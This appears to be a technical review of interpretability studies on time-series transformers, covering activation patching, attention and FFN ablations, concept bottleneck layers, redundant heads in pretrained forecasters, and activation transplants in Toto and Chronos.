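In the paper's second pair, the donor and recipient are both recordings of speaker 3. The model mistakes the recipient for speaker 8 and gives the true speaker a probability of 18.5%. The paper's appendix repeats the layer, head and timestep experiments for this pair, but not the combinations or the graph. The thesis reports combinations for its additional pair, in which the model mistakes a recording of speaker 2 for speaker 9. Kalnare introduces that pair as one with similar findings, so it may not be typical.

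| | Main pair | Second pair | Thesis pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True speaker, mistaken for | 2, for 3 | 3, for 8 | 2, for 9 |
| Starting probability | 0.107 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| ΔP for layers 0, 1, 2 | 0.89, 0.87, 0.82 | 0.67, 0.41, 0.55 | – |
| Strongest head | Layer 0, head 6: +0.68 | Layer 0, head 3: +0.19 | – |
| Timesteps that stand out | 1, 16, 21, 23 | 0, 3, 17, 23 | – |
| Best single site | Layer 0, head 7, timestep 21: +0.127 | – | Layer 0, head 4, timestep 24: +0.225 |
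| Probability with the best five sites | 0.540 | – | 0.835 |

Layer 0 has the largest effect in both of the paper's pairs, and this is the main finding that replicates. Two pairs are weak evidence, since with three layers the same layer would rank first in both about a third of the time by chance. The steady decline in effect from layer to layer does not replicate, because layer 2 had a larger effect than layer 1 in the second pair.

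The findings about heads replicate less well. In the second pair, patching the strongest head raised the probability of the true speaker only to about 0.37, a much smaller recovery than head 6 produced in the main pair. Here too the text and the heatmap disagree. In the text, heads 1 and 7 in layer 0 rank next after head 3, but in the heatmap head 6 is second at +0.15. The effects in other layers are also described as far smaller or negligible, although head 3 in layer 2 scored +0.13, higher than six of the eight heads in layer 0.

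Heads 0 and 5 in layer 0 give the clearest reason not to assign heads fixed roles. In the main pair, copying either one could restore the correct speaker. In the second pair, copying them lowered the probability of the correct speaker by 0.08 and 0.09. These heads may do the same computation in both pairs and supply evidence that helps with one recording and hurts with the other, but even then these results don't justify calling them "the heads that identify the speaker".

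The two timestep lists share only timestep 23, and two random sets of four timesteps out of 25 would share at least one about half the time. The lists may also be for different heads, which makes them harder to compare. The second pair's timestep plot has head 3 in its title but head 6 in its row label. The effects in that plot are tiny, and the largest in either direction is a loss of 0.036 at timestep 22. Timestep 21 is also harmful there, although it appears twice among the main pair's five best sites.

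In the second pair, the single-step effects sum to 0.10, while the effect of the whole head is 0.19 for head 3 and 0.15 for head 6. In both pairs, individual timesteps account for roughly half to two-thirds of a head's effect. The thesis pair doesn't show the drop after the sixth site. There, the probability rose with every site added, from 0.338 with one to 0.965 with ten.

### Late timesteps and padding

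The five strongest sites in the main pair and the five strongest in the thesis pair are all at timestep 16 or later, and three of the thesis pair's are at timestep 24, the end of the input. Kalnare suggests that the model may rely more on later input for the main pair's prediction. But many of the recordings don't last that long.

*JapaneseVowels* (Kudo, Toyama and Shimbo), a copy of the dataset on OpenML, gives the number of frames for each speaker. Dividing by the number of recordings gives an average length of 15.6 frames overall and 15.2 for speaker 2, the true speaker in both of these pairs. A recording of 15 frames ends at timestep 14. The token at timestep 16 could contain some speech, because the convolutions mix in four frames from either side, but the token at timestep 21 would come entirely from padding.

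The padding was probably not zeros, although Kalnāre and colleagues say in the paper that they padded with zeros. According to the thesis, the data came from aeon, a Python library for time-series machine learning, in a version that already had 25 frames per recording. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026), who maintain the archive behind aeon, confirm in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* that they release preprocessed versions of datasets whose series differ in length. Aeon's *Loading data with unequal length series or missing values* describes the padding in its classification datasets as the mean of the series plus a little random noise. In the project's code repository, *Transformer Time Series Interpretability Toolkit*, Kalnare also describes a training script that takes datasets from this archive by name.

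This matters because a mean, unlike zero, may differ between speakers. If the archive's maintainers took the mean separately for each of the 12 channels, every padded frame is a noisy copy of that recording's average spectrum, which would be strong evidence of who is speaking. Even a single frame is often enough to identify the speaker. On OpenML, naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, misidentifies the speaker for only 14% of frames, although the frame and recording numbers give it some help. Ten padded frames containing the average of the whole recording could be easier to classify than the speech. If the maintainers took one mean across all channels, the padding would reveal much less. The aeon documentation doesn't specify which mean they used.

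Late sites could also carry speaker information even if the padding were blank. Neither the paper nor the thesis describes a mask, which would normally make attention ignore padded positions. Without one, a padded position has its own query, so attention can copy information into it from the real frames. That information can then reach the output head, which takes the largest values over time. A large effect at timestep 21 could therefore come from speech at timestep 5. Head 6 also gives its highest attention weights to some of the final positions, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

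The amount of padding could help the model identify speakers, since their average recording length ranges from 12.6 frames for speaker 8 to 19.9 for speaker 4. A model that used length could do better than chance, but individual recordings vary so widely that length alone could hardly get it near 97.57%. Length also seems a weak explanation for these errors. The confused speakers have similar averages, at 15.2 and 13.7 frames in the main pair, 13.7 and 12.6 in the second, and 15.2 and 14.6 in the thesis pair.

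The same doubt applies to a waveform pattern that Kalnāre and colleagues link to one of their sparse-autoencoder features. The pattern occurs around timestep 22 in speaker 8's recordings, which are the shortest on average.

The original files would show where the speech ends in the recordings used for patching. The paper gives the recordings' ID numbers, which match the order of speakers in the original test file when counted from zero. The donor and recipient of the main pair, numbers 33 and 44, should therefore be the third and fourteenth test recordings of speaker 2. Counting the frames in each would show whether timestep 21 is speech or padding.

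A stronger test would be to retrain the model on recordings of their original lengths, with padded positions masked in both attention and the final maximum. The model then could not use the contents of the padding or store information in the blank positions. If timesteps late in each recording, relative to its own length, still had the largest effects, that would show that the end of the vowel matters. The aeon library used to load 25-frame recordings by default but now returns the unequal-length ones, so a researcher who wants to reproduce the published numbers exactly has to request the equal-length version.

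## Attention and feed-forward layers in forecasting models

Kalnāre and colleagues copied only attention outputs in their speech classifier, so their results don't show how much its feed-forward layers contribute. Kim and Kim compare attention and feed-forward layers in three forecasters: PatchTST, iTransformer and CATS, a 2024 model that processes its input through cross-attention. They trained each model on eight public benchmarks. Four contain readings from electricity transformers (ETTm1, ETTm2, ETTh1 and ETTh2), and the others cover weather, electricity use, exchange rates and road traffic. Every model predicts the next 96 steps, PatchTST from the previous 336 steps and the other two from the previous 96. The data are standardised, so a mean squared error (MSE) of 1 is roughly what a forecaster would get by always predicting the average.

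### Restoring one component at a time

Shuffling PatchTST's input adds error. The table shows how much of that added error disappears when Kim and Kim restore the first layer's attention or FFN. The last column gives the share that disappears when they restore attention.

| Dataset | Error added by shuffling | Recovered by attention | Recovered by FFN | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 1.129 | 0.229 | 0.473 | 20% |
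| Traffic | 1.071 | 0.108 | 0.262 | 10% |
| Electricity | 0.691 | 0.058 | 0.085 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.112 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 32% |
| ETTm2 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 22% |
| ETTh1 | 0.637 | 0.007 | 0.202 | 1% |
| Exchange | 0.183 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 3% |
| ETTh2 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0% |

Restoring attention lowers the error by 0.036 to 0.229 on four datasets and by at most 0.022 on the other four, ETTm2, ETTh1, Exchange and ETTh2. Kim and Kim point out that attention also adds almost nothing on these last four in their probing experiments. They acknowledge that this match holds only for absolute error. As a share of the added error, the reduction is largest on Weather, which is barely in the upper group, and second largest on ETTm2, which is in the lower group.

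That leaves ETTh1, ETTh2 and Exchange as the only datasets on which restoring attention clearly does very little. PatchTST is also much smaller on these three than on the others, with 16 numbers per token vector instead of 128 and four heads instead of 16. The weak effect of attention could therefore come from the size of the model rather than the data.

The sample is also narrow. Each figure averages 300 comparisons, but these come from three trained copies of the model and the same 100 test windows. The windows start one step apart, so on hourly data they all start within about four days.

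### Why the test favours the FFN

Restoring the FFN recovers more than restoring attention on every dataset except Weather, but this says little about which component does more, because attention comes first in the layer. Let *x* be the clean stream that enters the layer and *a* the clean output of attention, and let *x*′ and *a*′ be the corrupted versions. Leaving normalisation aside, the stream leaves the layer as follows:

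| Run | Stream after the layer |
|---|---|
| Corrupted | *x*′ + *a*′ + FFN(*x*′ + *a*′) |
| Attention restored | *x*′ + *a* + FFN(*x*′ + *a*) |
| FFN restored | *x*′ + *a*′ + FFN(*x* + *a*) |

The restored FFN output was computed from *x* + *a*, so it reflects both the clean token and clean attention. When attention is restored instead, the FFN's input still contains the corrupted token *x*′.

An FFN can score higher than attention in this comparison even if it only copies its input. Suppose that FFN(*y*) = *y*, and that *x* = 2 and *a* = 1 in the clean run and both are 0 in the corrupted run. The layer then outputs 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring attention raises the corrupted output to 1 + 1 = 2, while restoring the FFN raises it to 3. A copying FFN scores higher whenever the corruption changes the tokens more than it changes attention's output, which is likely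 under shuffling because it puts different content at nearly every position.

Kim and Kim therefore interpret only attention's recovery. They also attribute their iTransformer results to this bias. In that model, restoring the FFN recovered more than restoring attention in all five tests (0.408 against 0.073 on ETTh1, for example). Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the test can't show which component matters more in either model. Restoring attention while holding the FFN at its corrupted output would improve the test by separating attention's direct effect from what it passes on through the FFN.

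The bias doesn't explain every result. In PatchTST's third layer, restoring attention recovers 0.167 on Traffic, while restoring the FFN recovers only 0.035. On Electricity, restoring the FFN in that layer makes the forecast slightly worse, probably because the clean and shuffled runs have diverged too far by then.

### Reliance and need

Ablation avoids the problem of clean inputs because it copies nothing from another run. Kim and Kim set attention's output to zero in all three layers of a trained PatchTST and measured the error on the test set. They also trained new copies of PatchTST with attention's output fixed at zero from the start.

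| Dataset | MSE of full model | Attention removed after training | Trained without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.289 | +17.6% | +2.0% |
| ETTm2 | 0.164 | +11.4% | +0.6% |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | +1.6% | +0.4% |
| ETTh2 | 0.275 | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| Weather | 0.151 | +34.8% | +4.3% |
| Electricity | 0.130 | +22.5% | +3.1% |
| Exchange | 0.092 | +11.4% | −2.6% |
| Traffic | 0.367 | +26.3% | +5.4% |
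| Mean MSE | 0.2305 | +14.4% | +2.0% |

Removing attention from this trained network makes its forecasts 14.4% worse, which shows how much it relies on attention. PatchTST needs attention less than that figure suggests, because training it without attention lets its other weights adjust, and its forecasts are then 2.0% worse. On Exchange, removing attention from the trained model makes its forecasts worse, but a model trained without attention forecasts better than one trained with it.

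A model can rely heavily on a component that carries no information about the input. If attention added the same vector to every token of every series, for example, zeroing it would still shift the inputs to later layers, whose weights were trained with that vector present. Kim and Kim consider such a mismatch a likely cause of the extra error. Replacing attention's output with its average instead of zero would be a good way to check, since this would keep any constant part and remove only what varies with the input.

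PatchTST can manage without attention partly because its output head still combines all 42 tokens, although it simply adds their contributions together.

The small increase in error after retraining without attention is well replicated. Guo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *RAM*, had already trained PatchTST without attention on seven of these datasets, and its error at the 96-step horizon rose by an average of 2.2%. Kim and Kim found a 2.3% increase on the same seven.

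Kim and Kim did not train a model without the FFN, so their results show that the FFN is enough for nearly the same accuracy, but not that PatchTST needs it. Guo and colleagues removed the FFN from their attention-free PatchTST, leaving a nearly linear model. The error averaged over four horizons rose by 7.1% on Weather and 6.1% on Traffic but fell by just under 1% on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm2. PatchTST apparently needs neither attention nor the FFN on these three benchmarks, so they are poorly suited to finding mechanisms that forecasting requires.

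### Do the layers degenerate into MLPs?

Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, go further and argue that time-series transformers degenerate into MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), meaning that the FFNs do all the useful computation and attention contributes almost nothing. In their main experiment, they replace the table of attention weights in PatchTST and train the model with the replacement. They test four replacements: all zeros; the identity matrix, so that each token attends only to itself; an equal weight of 1/*T* for all *T* tokens; and a single learned table used for every input.

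With zeros, the 96-step error fell or stayed the same on all five datasets in Liang and colleagues' detailed results. On ETTh1, for example, it fell from 0.404 to 0.384. The baseline was weak, however, so these results are not good evidence that attention is harmful. Kim and Kim get 0.375 from the full PatchTST on ETTh1, and Liang and colleagues report 0.383 for an unmodified PatchTST in another experiment. The safer conclusion is that removing attention changes little, in line with the other retraining studies.

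Attention lets tokens share information and sets, for each input, how much each token takes from the others. The equal-weights version is more informative because it removes only the second function. Liang and colleagues found that setting attention to zero reduced PatchTST's accuracy somewhat on Electricity and Traffic, whereas equal weights did not.

The contrast is sharper in Timer, a pretrained forecaster. Setting attention to zero raised its error by 16% on Electricity and 13% on Traffic, while equal attention weights raised it by only about 2% on both. Timer clearly benefits from sharing information between tokens, although Liang and colleagues count their results on pretrained models as consistent with degeneration into MLPs. The model mostly does not need to compute new attention weights for each input.

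They also disturbed attention in a model that was already trained, using

weights = (1 − *α*) · softmax(scores + noise) + *α*/*T*.

At *α* = 1 every token gets the same weight. The error hardly changed, even at the strongest settings, whereas a comparable disturbance of the FFN raised it substantially. The difference from the 14.4% that Kim and Kim measured may arise because zeroing removes the average value vector, while equal weights still let it through. If both results hold for the same model, much of the 14.4% comes from losing that average rather than from losing the ability to weight tokens differently. Running both interventions on one trained PatchTST would test this.

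Two further experiments by Liang and colleagues are consistent with these results. They lengthened PatchTST's tokens until a single token held the entire input, so attention had no other tokens to combine, and the error stayed about the same. They also zeroed the position vectors in a trained PatchTST, and its error remained at 0.142. The same change cut the accuracy of an image transformer from 89.8% to 32.4%. PatchTST can do without position vectors because its output head has separate weights for each position.

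The evidence is much weaker for iTransformer. Liang and colleagues' detailed results for it are identical to those for PatchTST at all four horizons, including the standard deviations. This must be a copying error, so the figures can't support the claim.

Real benchmarks may not require attention, so Liang and colleagues also built a dataset where it should help. A triangular bump appears on a sine wave every 80 steps, and the size of each bump depends only on the previous one, according to a small set of rules. PatchTST still failed to develop a useful mechanism. It didn't learn all the rules, and its attention gave the tokens with bumps no more weight than the others.

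They first attribute the failure to the linear embedding, which they argue gives attention poorly organised vectors to compare. This can't be the whole explanation, because learned attention still made little difference in their follow-up with a nonlinear MLP embedding. The error on Weather was 0.154 with learned attention and 0.155 with equal weights. They suggest that the deeper problem is how little data a token contains, since PatchTST expands 16 numbers into a vector of 128.

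### How the choice of token shifts the roles

Kim and Kim offer a different explanation, that a patch token already contains the points the FFN needs. They tested whether linear probes could predict properties of a 16-point segment from its token vector. The three main properties are the segment's variance, the size of its step-to-step changes, and how evenly its power is spread over frequencies. For each property, the probe predicts which quarter of the dataset the segment falls in, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

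A linear probe can't detect variance from raw values. The two-point segments (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both vary and their midpoint (0, 0) does not, but a linear function always scores the midpoint halfway between the other two, so it can't score both of them higher. The segment has to pass through a nonlinear operation first. In PatchTST's first layer, attention raises the probe's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points and the FFN raises it by another 20.4, for a total of 26.8. When PatchTST is trained without attention, the FFN alone raises it by 28.8.

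This explains how the FFN can take over. A nonlinear probe can already read these properties from the embedding with 91–99% accuracy on the four datasets tested, so the FFN adds no information about the segment and only puts existing information into a form that a linear output head can use. The probes don't show that forecasts depend on these properties. Kim and Kim tested this by erasing single properties from the activations to see whether forecasts got worse, but the results were inconclusive, partly because the erasure removed between 33% and 94% of the dimensions.

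In iTransformer, where each token holds a variable's whole history, the order reverses, and attention adds more than the FFN (13.8 points versus 5.5). This is odd if the FFN only needs enough time steps in a token, because each token here has 96. The probe's labels probably explain part of the result. Kim and Kim compute them before the model normalises each series, which removes its mean and spread. Each token therefore lacks its original variance, and the model can only infer it from other tokens through attention.

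Retraining provides better evidence that iTransformer needs attention. When Guo and colleagues trained it without attention, its error at the 96-step horizon rose by 11.1% on Traffic, which has 862 variables, and by 13.8% on Electricity, which has 321. On the four electricity-transformer datasets, which have seven variables each, the error fell by 1–3%. Attention between variables evidently helps when there are many related variables.

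Kim and Kim also trained PatchTST with a single value per token. A single value has no variance, so the model can compute variance only after attention combines values from different tokens. To probe 16-point segments, they averaged the vectors of 16 consecutive tokens. Attention now added 10.9 points and the FFN only 2.3. But ablating the FFN raised the error more than ablating attention did on all four datasets they tested. On ETTh1, the increases were 41.4% for the FFN and 5.8% for attention.

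The two results can both be right. The probes track three chosen statistics, and the forecast may depend on other work that the FFN does. Ablation measures the effect of losing that work, but its result also includes the harm from disturbing a trained network. The claim that attention leads with single-value tokens is therefore about where those three statistics become readable, and it does not imply that the FFN is unimportant.

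With two values per token, the FFN's gain jumps to between 13.0 and 31.4 points. But part of the jump may come from a change of task, because Kim and Kim now compute the probe's targets from the token's own two values, and two of the three properties then reduce to the size of the difference between those values.

### Comparing three architectures by ablation

Since patching favours the FFN, Kim and Kim compare the architectures by removing each component from all layers of the trained models. The table gives the average percentage rise in error over the eight datasets. PatchTST's figure for attention is 15.7% rather than 14.4% because the table averages the percentage rises instead of calculating the percentage rise in average error.

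| Model | Attention removed | FFN removed | Attention cost ÷ FFN cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | +15.7% | +35.1% | 0.45 |
| iTransformer | +18.5% | +14.0% | 1.32 |
| CATS | +132.8% | +6.1% | 21.9 |

The large ratio for CATS, 21.9, follows from the model's design. CATS starts from learned query vectors, one for each stretch of the future, which contain no information about the particular series. The input reaches them only through cross-attention. Without it, the model has no information about the input except the mean and scale that normalisation adds back at the end. Removing cross-attention was therefore certain to make the forecasts much worse, so the ratio doesn't show whether CATS learned to use attention well.

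On average, the ratio of reliance on attention to reliance on the FFN is 0.45 for PatchTST and 1.32 for iTransformer, but individual datasets differ. PatchTST relies more on attention on Electricity and Traffic, and iTransformer relies more on the FFN on four of the eight datasets. Exchange lowers PatchTST's ratio considerably because removing the FFN more than doubles the error there. Without Exchange, the ratio is 0.65, still well below iTransformer's. The two models also differ in input length and in whether attention runs across time or across variables, so the gap can't be attributed to token choice alone.

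### Training a component to carry a named concept

All these studies start with a trained model and try to work out what its parts do. In *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series*, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2026) instead choose the concepts first, train parts of the model to represent them, and use activation patching to check the result. Their model is Autoformer, a 2021 forecaster that receives the date and time of each step along with the values.

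They split the output of one sublayer, either attention or the FFN, into three parts. During training, the first part learns to resemble the output of a simple linear forecaster, the second learns to resemble the hour of the day, and the third is free. They also remove the residual connection around this sublayer, because information could otherwise bypass it. The training loss is

(1 − *α*) · forecast error + *α* · (1 − average similarity),

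with *α* = 0.3 on the real datasets. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, checks whether examples that are close together in one set of vectors are also close together in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and scale.

For the patching test, van Sprang and colleagues use electricity data and delay the timestamps by 1 to 23 hours, which makes the forecasts worse. They then replace only the hour-of-day part's activations with those from a run with the correct timestamps. When the three parts are in the FFN, the error returns almost to its original level at every delay.

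The two inputs are unusually well matched, since their values are identical, only the hour differs, and every position lines up with its counterpart. If the other two parts carried much information about the hour, they would still have carried the wrong hour and the forecast would not have recovered. Van Sprang and colleagues also conclude that the model uses the hour only in this layer of the encoder, but that doesn't follow, because the next layer receives the restored activations and may well use them.

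Patching was less successful in the attention version. In an earlier preprint, *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) found that restoring the hour-of-day head made forecasts worse when the delay was small. Patching worked in the FFN version, even though its hour-of-day component had a similarity score of only 0.77, compared with 0.99 in the attention version. A component can therefore match a concept almost perfectly without being a reliable place to intervene on it, which became clear only through patching.

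The constraint's effect on accuracy varies by dataset. The 2026 paper compares the FFN version with an unconstrained Autoformer of the same size. The FFN version's error is 12% higher on the electricity-transformer data and 8% higher on a dataset of influenza cases, nearly the same on weather and exchange rates, and lower on electricity use and traffic. The concepts have to be chosen before training, so the method can't be used to explain a model that has already been pretrained.

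## Removing, transplanting and steering activations in pretrained models

The components of a pretrained forecaster have no assigned concepts, so researchers have to look for concepts after training. They remove components, transplant activations from one run into another, or steer the forecast by adding a direction to the activations. Every later layer builds on the edited activations, so almost any of these edits will change the output. A changed output can mean that the model uses a concept such as "trend" in its ordinary forecasts, or only that the edit can alter the forecast. Researchers need controls to distinguish these two cases, and the studies differ greatly in how many they ran.

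### Removing whole layers

In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) removed components from five pretrained forecasters: Chronos, TimesFM 2.5, Toto, Moirai and Chronos-Bolt, a version of Chronos that uses patch tokens. They removed each component by setting its output to zero, and removed a whole layer by zeroing all its heads and its FFN. TimesFM 2.5 has 20 layers with 16 heads each, and the other models have 12 layers with 12 heads each.

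In all five models, removing the middle layers changed the forecasts least, and removing the first or last ones changed them most. This comparison used rank correlation, which depends only on whether two forecasts put their high and low values in the same places, so a forecast with the right shape at the wrong level would get a perfect score. Bao and colleagues therefore also measured the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average error by that of a simple baseline. By this measure too, each model had layers that could be removed with little increase in error.

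The effect of removing attention heads can depend heavily on the layer. Removing all 16 heads from layer 10 of TimesFM 2.5 (counting from zero) left the error about the same on nearly all of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks, while removing all the heads from layer 0 raised it by at least 25% on almost all of them.

The pattern is less clear for attention alone. Removing attention heads did the least harm in Toto's layers 2, 9, 10 and 11, and layer 11 is the last layer. That layer still matters as a whole, so its importance probably comes mostly from its FFN. Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy with half of its FFNs removed, while Toto was much more sensitive to losing them. However, the available Chronos-Bolt weights were pretrained partly on GIFT-Eval data, so some of the model's tolerance may come from earlier exposure to the benchmark's data.

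A layer may be dispensable because it does very little or because other layers do the same work. To investigate, Bao and colleagues applied Chronos's output head to the residual stream after each decoder layer, as if the model ended there. Across 117 inputs from simulated chaotic systems, the middle layers did not improve the forecast. The predicted distribution became more spread out in these layers, and the last layer narrowed it again. This suggests that the middle layers do little, but an early readout can miss useful work, because a middle layer may prepare information in a form that the output head can't yet read.

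In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) compared activations between layers of MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai using centred kernel alignment, the same similarity measure as van Sprang and colleagues. The larger models contained blocks of consecutive layers with very similar activations. Keeping only the first and last layer of each block cut inference time by up to 52% with little loss of accuracy.

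Similar activations before and after a layer are, on their own, weak evidence that the layer can be skipped. If the residual stream has length 100 and the layer adds a vector of length 5, the activations will look almost identical, but the forecast could still depend on the added vector. Skipping the layers tests this directly, and the result agrees with the removal experiments by Bao and colleagues.

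### Choosing heads by stable rank

Within a layer, Bao and colleagues chose which heads to remove from the weights alone, without running any data. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors with a matrix *M*, the product of its query and key matrices. The singular values of *M*, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, give the strength of *M* along each of its main directions. The stable rank is

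(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 103/100 = 1.03, and the head compares tokens almost entirely along one direction. For 5, 5, 5 and 5 it is 100/25 = 4, and four directions count equally. Bao and colleagues expect heads with a low stable rank to be specialised and those with a high one to average loosely over the series, so they generally remove the high ones first. For each layer, they found the smallest number of heads that kept the GIFT-Eval error within 1% of the original. They then cut several layers at once:

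| Model | Heads removed | FFNs removed | Rise in MASE | Rise in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Toto | 29% | 0 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Toto | 29% | 1 | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| Toto | 43% | 0 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | 10.7% | 6.4% |

In Toto, removing one FFN after removing 42 heads added more damage than removing the heads had caused. Results also varied a lot by task. TimesFM 2.5 lost only 6.1% overall, but its error rose by 5% or more on at least 52 of the 97 tasks.

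These results show that the models can do without many heads, but they are weaker evidence that stable rank identifies which ones to remove. Stable rank ignores scale, so multiplying *M* by 10 leaves it unchanged even though the softmax then receives scores ten times as large and attention becomes much sharper. Removing heads from high to low stable rank worked better than the reverse in several of the most dispensable layers, but Bao and colleagues found no consistent trend with depth. They also used GIFT-Eval both to decide how many heads each layer could lose and to measure the final loss of accuracy, which makes the loss look somewhat smaller than it would on new data. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random from TimesFM 2.5, and the forecasts became far worse. They show this only in example plots, so it's hard to say how large the advantage of stable rank is on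 average.

### Heads that copy the context

Pretrained forecasters often continue a series by repeating an earlier stretch of it, which is called context parroting. Bao and colleagues traced this behavior in Chronos to some of the decoder's 144 cross-attention heads, through which each forecast step draws on the encoded history. In a "sharp" head, a forecast step gives most of its weight to a few past steps, often just one. The past step with the most weight moves forward one step each time the forecast does, as expected if the head were copying the series in order. A "diffuse" head spreads its weight widely.

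Removing the most diffuse 32% of Chronos's heads left the copying intact. Removing a single sharp head, head 10 in layer 4, destroyed the structure of the forecasts for a monthly series and a simulated chaotic system. The comparison is a useful control because it shows that removing heads doesn't always break the forecast. But the evidence is a handful of examples, each continued for 512 steps. Chronos feeds every predicted value back in as input, so a small early error can grow until it ruins the forecast. Measuring only the next-step error, for series with and without repeated stretches, would test the head's role in copying more directly.

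Bao and colleagues also attribute seasonality bias, a tendency to forecast one regular cycle, to specific heads, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing six sharp heads from Chronos destroyed the structure of its forecast for a weekly series of electricity-transformer data. In a daily solar series, where the model wrongly predicts a nearly constant value, removing one sharp head made no difference. In TimesFM 2.5, strongly seasonal forecasts kept their cycle even without 51% of the heads, provided that the heads to remove were chosen by stable rank. These examples suggest that a few heads are enough to continue a cycle, but they don't explain why a model would forecast a cycle that isn't there.

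Language models have induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Bao and colleagues looked for them in Chronos by feeding it 32 random tokens repeated four times. Twelve of the 144 heads qualified as induction heads and ten as sharp heads, with two in both groups. They describe this overlap as better than random, but chance alone would produce an overlap of two or more about a fifth of the time. With looser thresholds, over half of the induction heads also counted as sharp, while the share of sharp heads that were induction heads stayed near 20%. Most of the heads that copy in Chronos therefore don't pass the standard test from language models, perhaps because real series rarely repeat exactly.

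### A periodicity circuit in a language model

In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind periodic forecasts in the language model Qwen3-0.6B. They converted the values of each series into 1,024 tokens. In one version, they trained only the input embeddings and the output head, leaving the 28 layers in between as they were after language training.

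They zeroed each of the model's 448 heads and 28 FFNs in turn. For each one, they measured the rise in loss on 100 periodic series, such as sine and square waves, and on 80 series without a cycle, such as noise, straight lines and random walks. The two components with the largest effects on periodic series were both in layer 1:

| Removed | Rise in loss, periodic series | Rise in loss, other series |
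|---|---|---|
| FFN in layer 1 | 5.75 | 2.31 |
| Head 4 in layer 1 | 4.50 | 0.69 |
| Sum of the two | 10.25 | 3.00 |
| Both removed together | 15.50 | 2.38 |

On periodic series, removing both components together did 1.51 times as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. None of the other 27 pairs among the eight strongest components had a ratio above 1.2. On series without a cycle, removing both did less damage than the sum. A general breakdown of the network is therefore a less likely explanation, because it should have appeared on those series too.

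Roger and colleagues take the excess damage from removing both the head and the FFN as a sign that they work as a composed circuit, and they interpret totals below the sum as compensation. The AND and OR arrangements described by Heimersheim and Nanda suggest the reverse. If the FFN could only work with the head's output, removing both would do no more damage than removing either one. Damage would exceed the sum if each component could partly do the other's work, so the head and FFN may be partial substitutes instead of steps in a chain. Loss is also not a linear scale, so some of the excess could come from how the damage is measured.

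The same components also matter for text. Removing the FFN and the four heads most selective for periodic series raised the loss on 2,000 Wikipedia passages by an average of 4.53. Many of the worst-affected passages contained lists or repeated phrasing, while the least affected were mostly dense prose. Roger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and some of the worst-affected passages have no obvious repetition. They also argue that the components interact, because removing any single head raises the loss on text by no more than 0.04. But the group includes an entire FFN, and they don't report the effect on text of removing it alone.

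As in Kim and Kim's ablations, zeroing can also do damage by disrupting later layers, so this study's best evidence that the components are related to periodicity comes from the series without cycles.

### Moving the statistics of a crash

In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) tested whether Toto and Chronos have an internal concept of a market crash. Each input was 128 daily values of the NASDAQ-100 share index. Three inputs came from the crashes of 2000, 2008 and 2020, and three from calm periods in 2007, 2017 and 2019.

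Ordinary activation patching would copy the crash run's activation at each position into the calm run. Sanyal and colleagues instead transplanted two statistics, the mean and the standard deviation across all positions. They did this separately for each dimension of a layer's output:

new activation = (recipient − recipient's mean) / recipient's standard deviation × donor's standard deviation + donor's mean.

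Suppose one dimension has the values 1, 3, 1, 3 in the calm run, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the donor's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 4, the new values are 6, 14, 6, 14. The recipient keeps its own pattern over time but takes on the donor's level and spread. This largely avoids the alignment problem, since no donor value has to match a particular day.

The method works differently in Toto. Sanyal and colleagues chose an input of 128 days because Toto turns it into two patch tokens of 64 days. Subtracting the mean of two unequal values and dividing by their standard deviation always gives −1 and 1, so the transplant keeps only which of the recipient's values was larger. If the recipient's values are 3 and 7 and the donor's are 10 and 4, the new values are 4 and 10, which are the donor's values in the opposite order. The transplant in Toto is therefore almost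 the same as copying the crash activation, with some dimensions swapped between the two tokens. Most of the recipient's pattern survives only in Chronos, which has one token per day.

Transplanting crash statistics into a calm period made both models forecast a sharp fall, and transplanting calm statistics into a crash period made the forecast more stable. The effect had the same direction in four sizes of Chronos, from 8 million to 710 million parameters. Statistics from the 2000 crash produced steeper falls than those from 2008, and those from 2020 produced milder ones. In simulated prices, transplanting statistics from more severe crashes also produced steeper forecast falls and wider prediction intervals.

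Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the models have a graded concept of a crash. A simpler explanation is that the donor periods slope downwards and the transplant carries that slope. Their simulations don't separate these explanations, because raising the severity increases the downward drift, the volatility, and the number and size of sudden drops together. The 2020 input runs from the end of January to early June, by which time the index had regained its losses, so the slope alone would predict a milder forecast. They report no control donors. A donor with a steady decline and no panic would show whether the models distinguish a crash from a falling line. A donor with the same daily changes in shuffled order would test whether the timing of the drops matters, and transplanting random statistics of the same size would show how easily the forecast falls.

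They also found that the cosine similarity between activations from the 2000 and 2008 crashes rose from 0.19 in Toto's first layer to 0.97 in layer 11, which they interpret as the model forming a concept of a crash. But the similarity between the 2008 crash and the calm period of 2017 also rose, from −0.31 to 0.74, so much of the convergence is not specific to crashes. The experiments show that realistic activations can push the forecasts up or down, but they do not establish whether either model represents anything more specific than direction and volatility.

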